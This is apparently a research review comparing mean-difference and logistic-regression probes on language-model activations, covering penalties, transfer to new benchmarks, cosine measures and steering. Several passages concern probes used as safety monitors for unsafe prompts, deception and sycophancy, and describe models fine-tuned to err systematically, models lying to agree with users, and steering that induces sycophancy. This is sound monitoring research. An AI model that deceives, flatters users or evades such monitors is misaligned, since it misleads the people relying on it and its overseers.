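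Even with more examples than dimensions, unpenalized regression can give large weights to low-variance directions because of chance correlations with the label. Suppose a direction has standard deviation σ and no true relation to the label. In a sample of n examples, its covariance with the label is typically about σ times the label's standard deviation, divided by √n. Unpenalized regression divides this covariance by σ², so the weight grows as σ shrinks. With 100 examples and a balanced 0/1 label, a direction with σ = 1 gets a typical weight of 0.05, while one with σ = 0.01 gets a weight of 5. A ridge penalty with λ/n = 1 changes the divisor to σ² + 1, which reduces these weights to 0.025 and about 0.0005.

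In the birth-year experiment, activations had 4,096 dimensions. For 3,976 principal directions, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero, so chance could account for most of these covariances. On an 80/20 split of the prompts, the unpenalized probe's mean squared error was 0.05 on the training part and 0.38 on the held-out part. The ridge probe's error was nearly the same on both, at 0.27 and 0.28. These probes predict a continuous quantity, and Emneby and colleagues leave the corresponding theory for logistic probes to future work.

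*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied penalties for logistic probes and found that a linear classifier could separate the training examples perfectly in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. Its method, also called RAPTOR, standardizes the activations, tries 100 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. It then refits the probe and converts the weights back to the original coordinates.

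Tuning the penalty of a logistic probe raised its average accuracy in a comparison across six language models and six datasets on subjects such as sentiment, sarcasm and factual statements. At the layer with the best validation accuracy, the tuned probe averaged 86.6% on test data, 3.1 percentage points above a logistic probe with a fixed penalty and 4.0 above a mean-difference probe. Averaged over all layers, its advantages were 3.5 and 7.2 points.

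The fixed-penalty results show why "trained" is too broad a category. The mean difference beat the fixed-penalty probe at the selected layer in all six models on the Common dataset, by as much as 4.1 points, but lost to it in all six on the sarcasm data. A comparison with a single untuned logistic probe can therefore favour either method. Part of the mean difference's deficit may come from its threshold rather than its direction, because Gao and colleagues placed the threshold halfway between the class means and measured accuracy instead of AUROC.

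Tuning the penalty also made the probe's direction more reproducible. The researchers retrained each probe 20 times, each time without a random fifth of the data, and computed the cosines between the resulting directions. The median cosine was 0.90 with tuned penalties and 0.81 with the fixed penalty. The mean difference was more stable on average than either, as expected of a method that only takes averages.

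*RAPTOR* explains these results with a simplified model in which activations are normal and uncorrelated. Part of the learned weight vector lies along the true direction, and the rest is noise at right angles to it. If these parts have lengths α and σ, the cosine between two probes trained on separate samples should be about α²/(α² + σ²). The penalty changes the relative sizes of α and σ, and the theory predicts that accuracy depends on the number of examples divided by the number of dimensions. When Gao and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes, accuracy rose and fell largely as predicted, with a median correlation of 0.90. But the number of dimensions stayed fixed within each test, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this ratio from that of sample size alone.

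### When the data in use differ

The discriminant probe subtracts the second coordinate because it is correlated with the first. If a developer uses the probe on texts where the two coordinates keep their variances but their correlation falls to 0, the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it. The variance of the discriminant score rises from 0.19 to 1.81, and its AUROC drops from 0.95 to 0.70. The mean-difference probe uses only the first coordinate, so its AUROC stays at 0.76.

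| Amount added to the diagonal of S | Weights | Angle from d | AUROC at correlation 0.9 | AUROC at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 42° | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | (1, −0.82) | 39° | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| mean difference | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The unpenalized probe is better than d when the correlation in use is above 0.45 and worse when it is below. Tuning the penalty on validation data can't protect against a change in the correlation if those data come from the same source as the training set. At a correlation of 0.9, the unpenalized probe would score best in validation, but it is the worst choice in the table if the correlation disappears.

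The trained probe does better under some other changes. Suppose the correlation stays at 0.9, but in use false statements are longer than true ones, which raises both coordinates of the false statements by 1 on average. The effect of length then cancels the effect of truth on the first coordinate, so its average is the same in both classes. The mean-difference probe falls to an AUROC of 0.50, while the discriminant probe subtracts most of the length effect and still reaches 0.93. A probe close to d is therefore safer when the way coordinates vary together changes, but it can be much more vulnerable when a property that was balanced in training becomes associated with the label.

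## Which probe detects better

Trained probes tend to detect a property better than mean-difference probes on new texts from the training datasets, contrary to claim (c). On unfamiliar datasets, the better probe varies by dataset, and the average gap can disappear. We would expect something like this from the covariance example, because a trained probe uses correlations between coordinates that may not hold in other datasets.

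### New prompts from familiar benchmarks

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared the two kinds of probe on nine instruction-following models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. The probes classified prompts from seven safety benchmarks as safe or unsafe. Each of three random splits used 70% of the prompts for training and 30% for testing. The reported number of predictions implies about 2,000 training prompts and 870 test prompts per split.

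Both methods use the activation at the last token of the prompt from every layer. The mean-difference method projects each layer's activation onto that layer's mean difference, while the other method standardizes the activation and scores it with a logistic-regression probe. In both methods, a further logistic regression then combines the layer scores into one. This gives the mean-difference method one trained weight per layer, and the methods differ only in how they score each layer.

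| Measure | Mean difference, all layers | Trained, all layers | Trained, best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| Detected at 1% false positives | 28% | 39% | 34% |
| Detected at 3% false positives | 47% | 64% | 56% |
| Detected at 5% false positives | 57% | 75% | 69% |

The trained method had the higher AUROC in every model, by 0.029 to 0.061. A trained probe at a single layer also beat the multi-layer mean difference in all nine models, so combining layers did not make up for the simpler scoring.

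The gap was less clear on the three benchmarks that Sim and Park had identified in advance as hard, which contain real users' prompts and human safety labels. AUROC was 0.854 for the mean difference and 0.886 for the trained method. At a 5% false-positive rate, the mean difference caught 42% of unsafe prompts and the trained method caught 48%, but at 1% both caught 19%. Each split has only about 400 test prompts from these benchmarks. If half are safe, a 1% rate allows about two false alarms, so the tie at 1% is weak evidence.

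A much smaller AUROC gap can still matter for monitoring. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested probes for harmful requests on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The test prompts came from the same two sources and three others, including a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The mean difference averaged an AUROC of 0.975 and the trained direction 0.982, but at a 1% false-positive rate the mean difference caught 71% of harmful prompts and the trained direction caught 80%.

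The difference in AUROC explains most of that difference. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982 would correspond to detection rates of 67% and 74%. When AUROCs are this high, a difference of a few thousandths can change the share of missed attacks by several percentage points.

Llorente-Saguer trained the direction in this experiment by maximizing a smooth version of AUROC, not by logistic regression. The smooth version is the average of σ(w · (xᵢ − xⱼ)) over all pairs of a harmful activation xᵢ and a harmless one xⱼ, where w has length 1 and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The search started from the mean difference d. When the score differences within pairs are small, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4, so the objective is close to 1/2 + (w · d)/4, which is largest when w points along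 d. Fixing the length of w can therefore work like a strong penalty in logistic regression, which also keeps the weights near the direction of d. The trained direction ended up only 9 degrees from d on average. A logistic probe with a weak penalty might have moved further from d and detected better or worse, so we can't infer much from this experiment about how such a probe would compare with the mean difference.

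### When a whole benchmark is new

Sim and Park also tested both methods on each of the seven benchmarks after training on the other six. Averaged over models and benchmarks, both methods had an AUROC of 0.889, but each did much better than the other in some cases.

| Benchmark left out of training | Mean difference | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.877 | 0.799 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.937 | 0.871 |
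| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| XSTest | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| BeaverTails | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.920 | 0.965 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.868 | 0.933 |

These differences are too consistent to be noise from one or two models. The mean difference did better in all nine models on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, and on JBB-Behaviors, a list of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. It did worse in all nine on DoNotAnswer and in eight of nine on WildJailbreak. A developer who knows only that future prompts will differ from the training data can't tell from these results which probe to choose.

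The average gap may disappear partly because the held-out test changes which prompts AUROC compares. In the main test, a positive and a negative prompt can come from different benchmarks. If some benchmarks contain a higher share of unsafe prompts than others, a trained probe can rank pairs correctly by detecting which benchmark each prompt came from. In the held-out test, both prompts in a pair come from the same benchmark, so detecting the benchmark doesn't help.

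Sim and Park attribute the change to how well each kind of probe separates the classes on new data. For each layer, they divide the difference between the classes' mean scores by the square root of the sum of the two class variances. They then average this ratio over the last third of the layers. If a layer's scores are normally distributed within each class, applying Φ to its ratio gives its AUROC, as in the covariance example.

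| Separation between classes | Mean difference | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| On the six training benchmarks | 1.04 | 2.70 |
| Share kept on the held-out benchmark, all seven | 119% | 43% |
| Share kept on the held-out benchmark, three hard ones | 92% | 31% |

The trained probe separates its training data about 2.6 times as sharply as the mean difference does, but it keeps only 43% of that separation on held-out benchmarks. Its separation falls from 2.70 to about 1.15, almost the same as the mean difference's 1.17. On the hard benchmarks, the trained probe reaches 0.85 and the mean difference 0.95. The mean difference's held-out separation is 119% of its training separation, which doesn't show that it improves on unfamiliar data. The training prompts come from six benchmarks and probably vary more within each class than prompts from one, which lowers the training figure.

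Much of the trained probe's drop in separation also seems to come from overfitting rather than from the new benchmark. The 2.70 was measured on the same prompts used to fit the weights, and in most of the nine models an activation has more dimensions than the main experiment has training prompts. Sim and Park also report results for unseen prompts from all seven familiar benchmarks, where the trained probe's separation falls to 1.54 on the scale used here. On a new benchmark, it falls further, to about 1.15. For normally distributed scores, these three values correspond to AUROCs of 0.997, 0.94 and 0.88. The two experiments use slightly different training sets, so the split is approximate, but it suggests that the 43% greatly overstates the effect of the new benchmark.

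In a related test, scores based on class means did better than logistic scores on the hard benchmarks. The class-mean score for an activation x is its distance to the safe mean minus its distance to the unsafe mean. The difference between the squared distances is 2d · x plus a constant, where d is the unsafe mean minus the safe mean. Dividing this by the sum of the two distances gives the score, which is therefore zero at the same boundary as a mean-difference probe with a midpoint threshold. Sim and Park summarised both kinds of score across layers in the same ways, such as by taking the most unsafe score at any layer or the share of layers on the unsafe side. With the hard benchmarks held out one at a time, the distance scores had an AUROC of 0.837 and the logistic scores 0.825. At a 5% false-positive rate, the distance scores detected 37.5% of unsafe prompts and the logistic scores 33.8%.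 Across all seven benchmarks, the logistic scores had a slightly higher AUROC, at 0.882 compared with 0.874.

A mean difference can also transfer badly between models. Llorente-Saguer computed it in base models and applied it to their instruction-following versions. The AUROC fell by at most 0.010 in three of four model families, but in Gemma-3 it fell by 0.057, and detection at a 1% false-positive rate dropped from 75% to 18%. The test didn't include a logistic probe, so we don't know whether one would have done better.

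### The same facts in another style

Testing a probe on a new benchmark changes topic, wording and labelling all at once, whereas *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* changes mainly the writing style. It uses a language model to rewrite 500 questions from a medical exam dataset, each with a right and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, patient questions, clinical notes and casual messages. The probes are trained on 400 facts in textbook style (800 texts), in four models with two to eight billion parameters.

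The table shows AUROC, averaged over the four models, for probes that read the last token of the question and probes that read the first token of the answer.

| Style of test text | Logistic, question token | Mean difference, question token | Logistic, answer token | Mean difference, answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.708 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
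| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.566 | 0.685 |
| Casual | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.598 | 0.653 |
| Average | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.652 | 0.679 |

At the question token, claim (c) looks true on average, but only because each probe does better on different styles. The logistic probe has a small lead on textbook, patient and casual texts, while the mean difference leads on clinical notes in all four models. The logistic probe does worst on clinical notes, which use clipped sentences and many abbreviations. Its textbook lead is uncertain because the probes differ by at most 0.045, while each model's confidence interval extends about 0.06 on either side.

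The scores for the other three styles are based partly on rewritten versions of the training facts, which could help either probe. On clinical notes about only unseen facts, the mean-difference probe scores 0.070 higher.

At the answer token, the trained probe leads by 0.072 on textbook texts and trails by 0.118 on clinical notes. This is the clearest case of a probe having an advantage on its training style but not on a distant one. Token position can also change the result considerably, since the same models, facts and types of probe give a near tie at one position and a sizeable gap at the other.

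The paper suggests that the logistic probe's penalty makes it rely too heavily on the textbook data. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that a stronger penalty moves the weights towards the mean difference. With 800 texts and activations of 2,304 to 4,096 numbers, the fixed penalty may instead have been too weak. Training the logistic probe at several penalty strengths and testing each version on clinical notes would distinguish the two explanations.

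### How the ranking changed in the quirky-models study

The best-known result in favour of the mean difference comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name Bob appears. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested whether the probes could still identify the true answer on Bob's hard questions, where the model no longer answers truthfully.

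The first version of the paper used only addition problems. The mean difference generalized best, with an AUROC of 0.81, and varied least from model to model. For comparison, the models' own answers to Alice's hard questions had an AUROC of 0.89. The result seemed to fit a pattern, since Marks and Tegmark had also found the mean difference more robust to changes in the data.

A later version of the paper uses 12 datasets and has a different winner. It measures how much of the gap a probe's AUROC closes between a floor, set by a probe that learns Bob's answers, and a ceiling, set by one that learns the true answers. Logistic regression on contrast pairs did best, closing 75% of the gap. A contrast pair consists of two copies of the question, each followed by one of the two possible answers, with their activations joined into one longer vector. The mean difference on the same contrast pairs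 closed 72%. When both probes read only the last token of the question, the mean difference closed 69% and logistic regression 68%.

The headline result changed mainly because the researchers added tasks. The original finding still held on addition, where the mean difference at the last question token closed 87% of the gap, compared with 74% for logistic regression at the same token and 81% for logistic regression on contrast pairs. The table compares the two probes at the last question token. It omits the datasets on capital cities and authors, where the floor and ceiling are so close that the percentages mean little.

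| Dataset | Mean difference | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 87% | 74% |
| Subtraction | 68% | 51% |
| Multiplication | 74% | 73% |
| Modular addition | 66% | 63% |
| Squaring | 63% | 59% |
| Geography (hemispheres) | 78% | 90% |
| Science questions | 39% | 43% |
| Sentiment | 74% | 82% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 65% | 83% |

The mean difference performs better on all five arithmetic tasks and worse on the other four. The first version happened to use an arithmetic task. The results don't explain why arithmetic differs, and nine datasets are limited evidence that performance depends on the subject.

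The averages also look further apart than they are, because the floor and ceiling average 0.53 and 0.87, which makes one percentage point of the gap worth only 0.0034 in AUROC. The two probes differ by about 0.003 at the last question token, and logistic regression leads by about 0.01 on contrast pairs. Switching logistic regression from the question token to contrast pairs gains about 0.024, more than any switch between the two kinds of probe. Mallen and colleagues also tested linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the mean difference for covariance. It closed only 60% of the gap, so the correction hurt on average, possibly because the covariance changes between Alice's and Bob's prompts or was poorly estimated from the training data.

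### Two results that cannot rank the probes

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared how well the probes separated 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions, matched for length, in Qwen3-0.6B. Both probes reached an AUROC of 1.0000 at their best layers and an accuracy of 99.75%, or one mistake in 400. But a classifier given only which words each prompt contained, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.991. Because the task was this easy, the probes could tie here and still differ considerably on harder tasks.

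The mean-difference probe and the full linear probe each score activations along a single direction with 1,024 entries. The linear probe's direction is its weight vector, and adding the constant b doesn't change the ranking. Nabi interprets the tie as evidence that one direction captures the distinction as well as a full probe with 1,024 weights, but the experiment can't show that one dimension does as well as many, because it compares two ways of choosing a direction.

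*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covers far more concepts. It tested concept detectors at two layers each in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, the detectors learned from 72 texts that contain it and 72 that don't. The researchers' main result is that methods based on the model's activations, such as the mean difference, detected concepts best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions from unlabelled text, were not competitive. The trained linear probe also uses activations, so this result doesn't by itself show that the mean difference detects concepts better than the trained probe.

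The benchmark's design may nonetheless suit the mean difference. Both detectors learn from individual tokens, and each token inherits the label of its whole text. In a text about a bridge, words such as "the" and "of" count as positive examples of the bridge concept. Logistic regression is trained to fit these misleading labels, while the mean difference averages over them. At test time, the highest-scoring token determines the text's score, so a high score on one irrelevant word causes a false alarm.

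The test also includes texts, absent from the training data, that use a related word in another sense. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training texts and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones, so a detector could learn to recognize the writer instead of the concept. Such a detector would wrongly flag these test texts, because GPT-4o mini wrote them too.

### Differences in set-up that can change the winner

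These comparisons differ in more than their subject matter, as the next table shows.

| Comparison | Training texts | Fitting the trained probe | Choice of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim and Park | about 2,000 | logistic regression, fixed penalty | all layers combined |
| Llorente-Saguer | 200 | smooth AUROC, starting from d | best for the mean difference on validation data |
| Medical answers | 800 | logistic regression, fixed penalty | best for the logistic probe on textbook test data |
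| Mallen and colleagues | up to 4,000 | logistic regression, fixed penalty | earliest with at least 95% of the best gain over chance |
| Wu and colleagues | 144 per concept | logistic loss on single tokens | two fixed layers per model |
| Nabi | 400, with cross-validation | logistic regression | best for each probe in cross-validation |

The choice of layer can favour one probe. In the medical comparison, both probes use the layer at which the logistic probe did best on the textbook test data, so they tied on average even though the choice favoured the logistic probe. Llorente-Saguer instead chose the layer at which the mean difference did best on validation data, and the trained direction still outperformed it. The choice of layer therefore probably doesn't explain either result.

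The penalty is a more serious problem for the ties. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, tuning the penalty produced most of the logistic probe's lead over the mean difference. The medical comparison and the quirky-models study both kept it fixed, so their logistic probes might have beaten the mean difference with a better penalty, at least on data like the training set.

Pooling across tokens may matter as much. Llorente-Saguer takes the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens and then applies the probe, while Wu and colleagues apply the probe to each token and then take the largest score. These can give different scores because the largest values of different coordinates can come from different tokens. Neither paper's result necessarily holds for a probe that reads only the last token.

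The number of training texts doesn't by itself explain which probe detects better. The trained direction has its clearest win with about 2,000 prompts, but it also wins with 200. The medical probes tie with 800 texts, and the probes in the quirky-models study nearly tie with up to 4,000. Because the models, tasks and penalties also differ between studies, we can't tell from these results how many examples a logistic probe needs to outperform the mean difference.

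## Whether the two probes find the same direction, and which one steers the model

Claim (b), that a trained probe's weights are parallel to the mean difference, is nearly true in some experiments and far from true in others, with measured cosines ranging from 0.07 to 0.99. In steering experiments, adding the mean difference often has a larger effect than adding the probe's weights, though this may be partly due to how researchers scale the vectors.

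### Measured cosines

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found the closest agreement in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B 50 training prompts per trait, with instructions either to show the trait or to suppress it, and averaged the activations over each response. The cosine between the logistic weights and the mean difference, averaged over layers, was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen for compassion, and 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen for honesty. The honesty cosines correspond to angles of about 20 and 37 degrees.

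*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the other extreme, a mean difference nearly orthogonal to the directions two other probes found. The paper studies conflicts between a developer's system prompt and a user, such as when the developer asks for JSON and the user asks for plain prose. The probes read the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and predict which instruction the model will follow. Averaged across layers, the absolute cosine between the mean difference d and the logistic weights was 0.069. It was 0.022 between d and the discriminant direction S⁻¹d, and 0.296 between the discriminant direction and the logistic weights. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012.

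The paper describes the three probes as equivalent classifiers, but their peak balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) were 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the discriminant. A classifier given only information about which instructions conflicted and how the prompts phrased them reached 0.80, so the mean difference barely improved on this baseline. Because the probes' accuracies differed this much, their low cosines don't show that unrelated directions can classify equally well.

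In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied single activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer directly, and labelled each activation by whether the copy led to the right answer. They trained 150 probes on these labels, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models, and used the Haufe relation to convert each probe's weights into a pattern. The median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99, but between the pattern and the weights it was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

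The 0.99 similarity between the pattern and d follows mostly from algebra, because multiplying discriminant weights by the covariance gives the mean difference on any dataset. It doesn't show that the trained probe points along d. Since the pattern is so close to d, the weights must typically be at a wide angle to d as well.

The weights also varied more with the training questions than the mean difference did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. Their median cosine was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other for the weights, and 0.99 for the mean difference. Any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, so the weights would probably differ more between independent samples.

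### Why the angles differ so much

Herbster and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower cosine for honesty to the greater overlap between its honest and dishonest activations. This fits the earlier result that a penalized logistic probe is a difference between class means in which each example is weighted by the probe's error on it. If d separates the classes widely, the errors within a class tend to be similar, and the weighting changes the direction little. If the classes overlap along d, a few hard examples can get most of the weight and turn the probe away from d.

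In this explanation, overlap means overlap along d. In the four-point example from the start of the report, d did not separate the classes perfectly, but another direction did, and the logistic weights were 45 degrees from d. The instruction probes show a similar pattern on real data, where the discriminant separated the classes much better than d did.

The number of training examples probably matters too. Herbster and colleagues' honesty data contain only 100 responses, while each Llama activation has 8,192 numbers. With so few examples, each response varies in directions that the others hardly share. A probe can use these directions to give all responses in a class similar scores, which also makes their weights in the average similar. This may help explain why all four cosines are fairly high, but not why Qwen's is lower for honesty than for compassion. The instruction probes were trained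 on 5,000 examples and the reasoning probes on thousands per task, so their training data held more information about the covariance and could move them further from d.

Herbster and colleagues also used a fixed penalty, while Mehrafarin and Konstas standardized the activations and chose each penalty by its AUROC on held-out questions. Standardizing can turn the weights away from d, as in the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 10. None of these studies varied the penalty, the sample size and the overlap separately on the same model, so we can't say how much each contributes.

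How small the cosine can get depends on how unequal the variances are. If the largest variance in S is κ times the smallest, the cosine between d and S⁻¹d is at least

2√κ / (κ + 1)

by an inequality due to Leonid Kantorovich. In the truth-and-length example, κ is 1.9/0.1 = 19 and the bound is 0.44. A cosine of 0.022 requires κ to be at least about 8,000. That isn't unusual for language models. In the birth-year activations of Emneby and colleagues, the largest principal variance is more than a million times the smallest, which would allow a cosine of 0.002. A cosine near zero can therefore result from correcting d for covariance, even if both directions detect the same property.

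### A cosine that counts only what varies

The plain cosine can mislead when some coordinates hardly vary. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The plain cosine is −0.98, so the probes look nearly opposite. But their scores have a correlation of 0.98, because the second coordinate contributes only 1% of each score's variance.

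The covariance-weighted cosine, also called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, corrects for this. For weight vectors w and v and data with covariance matrix Σ, it is

cos_Σ(w, v) = w · Σv / √((w · Σw)(v · Σv))

The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores, because its numerator is the covariance of the scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Anyone can therefore compute it by running both probes on the same texts and correlating the scores.

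In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used the weighted cosine to explain why some truth probes transfer to new domains and others don't. They trained logistic probes in Llama-3.3-70B on several kinds of statement, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds, and on replies in which the model lied to agree with the user. For each pair of datasets, they compared the similarity of the two probes with the AUROC of one probe on the other's dataset. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, and the plain cosine 56%. In simulations with five kinds of synthetic data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95.7%, and the plain cosine between 1% and 55%.

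The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, even when a probe transferred almost perfectly. The definitions probe, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary in fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. They also used a very weak penalty, so the weights in the remaining dimensions can be arbitrary.

A short calculation shows why the weighted cosine predicts detection. With the within-class covariance S in place of Σ, and the best discriminant S⁻¹d as the second probe, the formula simplifies to

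cos_S(w, S⁻¹d) = [w · d / √(w · Sw)] / √(d · S⁻¹d)

The part in brackets is the gap between the two classes' average scores under w, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The last factor is the same quantity for the best linear probe. The weighted cosine is therefore the fraction of the best possible separation that w achieves. In the truth-and-length example, the mean difference has a weighted cosine of 0.44 and a plain cosine of 0.74, so the plain cosine can also overstate how similar two directions are.

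If the instruction probes' scores are normal with equal variances, the balanced accuracies of 0.81 for the mean difference and 0.97 for the discriminant correspond to separations of about 1.8 and 3.8 standard deviations. The ratio of these separations gives a weighted cosine of about 0.47, compared with a plain cosine of 0.022. This estimate is rough, partly because the two accuracies come from different layers.

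The weighted cosine still requires labels. Ying and colleagues trained the second probe on the target dataset, and anyone with those labels could measure the first probe's AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is more useful for explaining a transfer failure or checking whether two probes would flag the same texts.

### How to compare steering vectors

To compare two steering directions, we have to decide how much of each to add. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gives that statement the probe score of the average true one. Others, including Bajwa and Poesio, adopted this calibration.

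For a probe with weights w, the calibrated vector is (w · d / w · w) w, where d is the mean difference. Its length is the length of d times the cosine between w and d. If the cosine is 0.3, the vector is 0.3 times as long as d and moves the activation only 9% of the way from one class mean to the other along d. The mean difference always gets the longest vector, so if it steers better under this calibration, the reason may be its direction, its length, or both. Repeating the comparison with vectors of equal length would separate the two effects.

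Li and colleagues had found that the mean difference steered better than logistic weights, and in 2023 Marks and Tegmark tested this on statements unlike the probes' training data. They showed LLaMA-2 models a Spanish word with a claimed English meaning, followed by "This statement is:", and measured the difference between the probabilities the model gave "TRUE" and "FALSE". They edited the activations at the end of the statement. A normalized effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and 1 means it gave false statements the same probability difference that true ones normally get, or the reverse.

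None of the training data contained Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, mean-difference directions from four sets of true and false statements had effects of 0.26 to 0.97, while logistic regression directions from the same sets had effects of 0.07 to 0.52. The mean difference had the larger effect in every comparison. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. When the directions were used to turn false into true, the effects were 0.58 to 0.81 for the mean difference and 0.54 to 0.61 for logistic regression. When they were used to turn true into false, both methods had effects close to 1, and logistic regression had the larger effect for two of the four training sets. Both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so one could not have predicted the large differences in the smaller model from their detection accuracy.

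### Three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio tested both detection and steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared five probes: the mean difference with last-token or mean pooling, and logistic regression with last-token, mean or attention pooling. They used each probe to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. The table shows AUROC on data from sources or domains not used in training.

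| Probe | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Mean difference, mean pooling | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic, mean pooling | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic, attention pooling | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

When probes use the same pooling, which one detects best doesn't depend on the behaviour. With mean pooling, logistic regression leads for deception, high stakes and sycophancy, by 0.023 to 0.043. With last-token pooling, the mean difference leads for deception and sycophancy and practically ties for high stakes. Bajwa and Poesio conclude that logistic regression is best for deception and high stakes, and the mean difference for sycophancy. Sycophancy differs because last-token pooling works best for it. The replies follow a template, and usually only the final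 word shows whether the assistant accepted the user's false claim.

Some of these leads are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals of the two best deception probes, 0.69 to 0.76 and 0.66 to 0.73, overlap widely. The deception figures also combine two test sets with very different results. The mean-difference probe with mean pooling reached 0.992 on 54 examples in which the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt, but no probe exceeded 0.706 on 742 role-play examples in which the answers differ.

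For steering, Bajwa and Poesio used the three directions that don't rely on the last token alone and added each to five neighbouring layers. In their main measure, adapted from Marks and Tegmark's, they added the direction to the tokens of a transcript without the behaviour and asked the model whether the behaviour was present, yes or no. The table shows the normalized effect of adding each calibrated vector once.

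| Transcripts | Mean difference | Logistic, mean pooling | Logistic, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, held-out facts | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Deception, role-play | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Deception, same answers | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| High stakes, held-out prompts | 1.54 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy, held-out claims | −0.53 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
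| Sycophancy, arithmetic | −0.92 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The mean difference has the largest effect for high stakes and on two of the three deception sets. Doubling the length of the vectors widens its lead over the mean-pooled logistic direction on held-out facts (1.53 against 0.13) and real conversations (1.34 against 0.32), but shrinks the lead on held-out high-stakes prompts, where all three directions have effects between 1.39 and 1.57. For sycophancy, only the attention probe's direction has a sizeable effect that rises steadily with vector length. The mean difference pushes the answer the wrong way at one vector length, then back up at two, to 0.68 and 0.40.

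Bajwa and Poesio suggest that mean pooling diluted the mean difference for sycophancy by averaging the informative last word with the shared template. Dilution alone should mainly shorten the vector, because when two replies to the same claim begin with the same words, the model's activations on those words are identical and cancel in the subtraction. The direction may have turned because of a difference between the two sets of examples. The user's claim is always false in the sycophantic examples but true in 29% of the non-sycophantic ones, so the mean difference also includes whatever the model represents about a user being wrong.

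Changes in the model's yes-or-no answer often did not carry over to the replies it wrote. Bajwa and Poesio steered the model as it wrote replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence. On held-out high-stakes prompts, doubling the mean difference raised the behaviour score from 4.1 to 7.5, while the logistic directions raised it to 5.3. On real conversations, where the same edit had moved the yes-or-no answer by 1.34, the behaviour score rose only from 1.7 to 2.4.

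For sycophancy, the two measures give conflicting results. Adding one length of the mean-difference vector raised rated sycophancy on arithmetic from 1.0 to 9.4, although the model became less likely to call a steered transcript sycophantic. Coherence fell from 8.2 to 4.2, and adding two lengths made the text completely incoherent. The attention direction, which did best on the yes-or-no measure, left rated sycophancy at 1.0. Which direction steers sycophancy therefore depends on whether we want the model to recognize sycophancy or to produce it.

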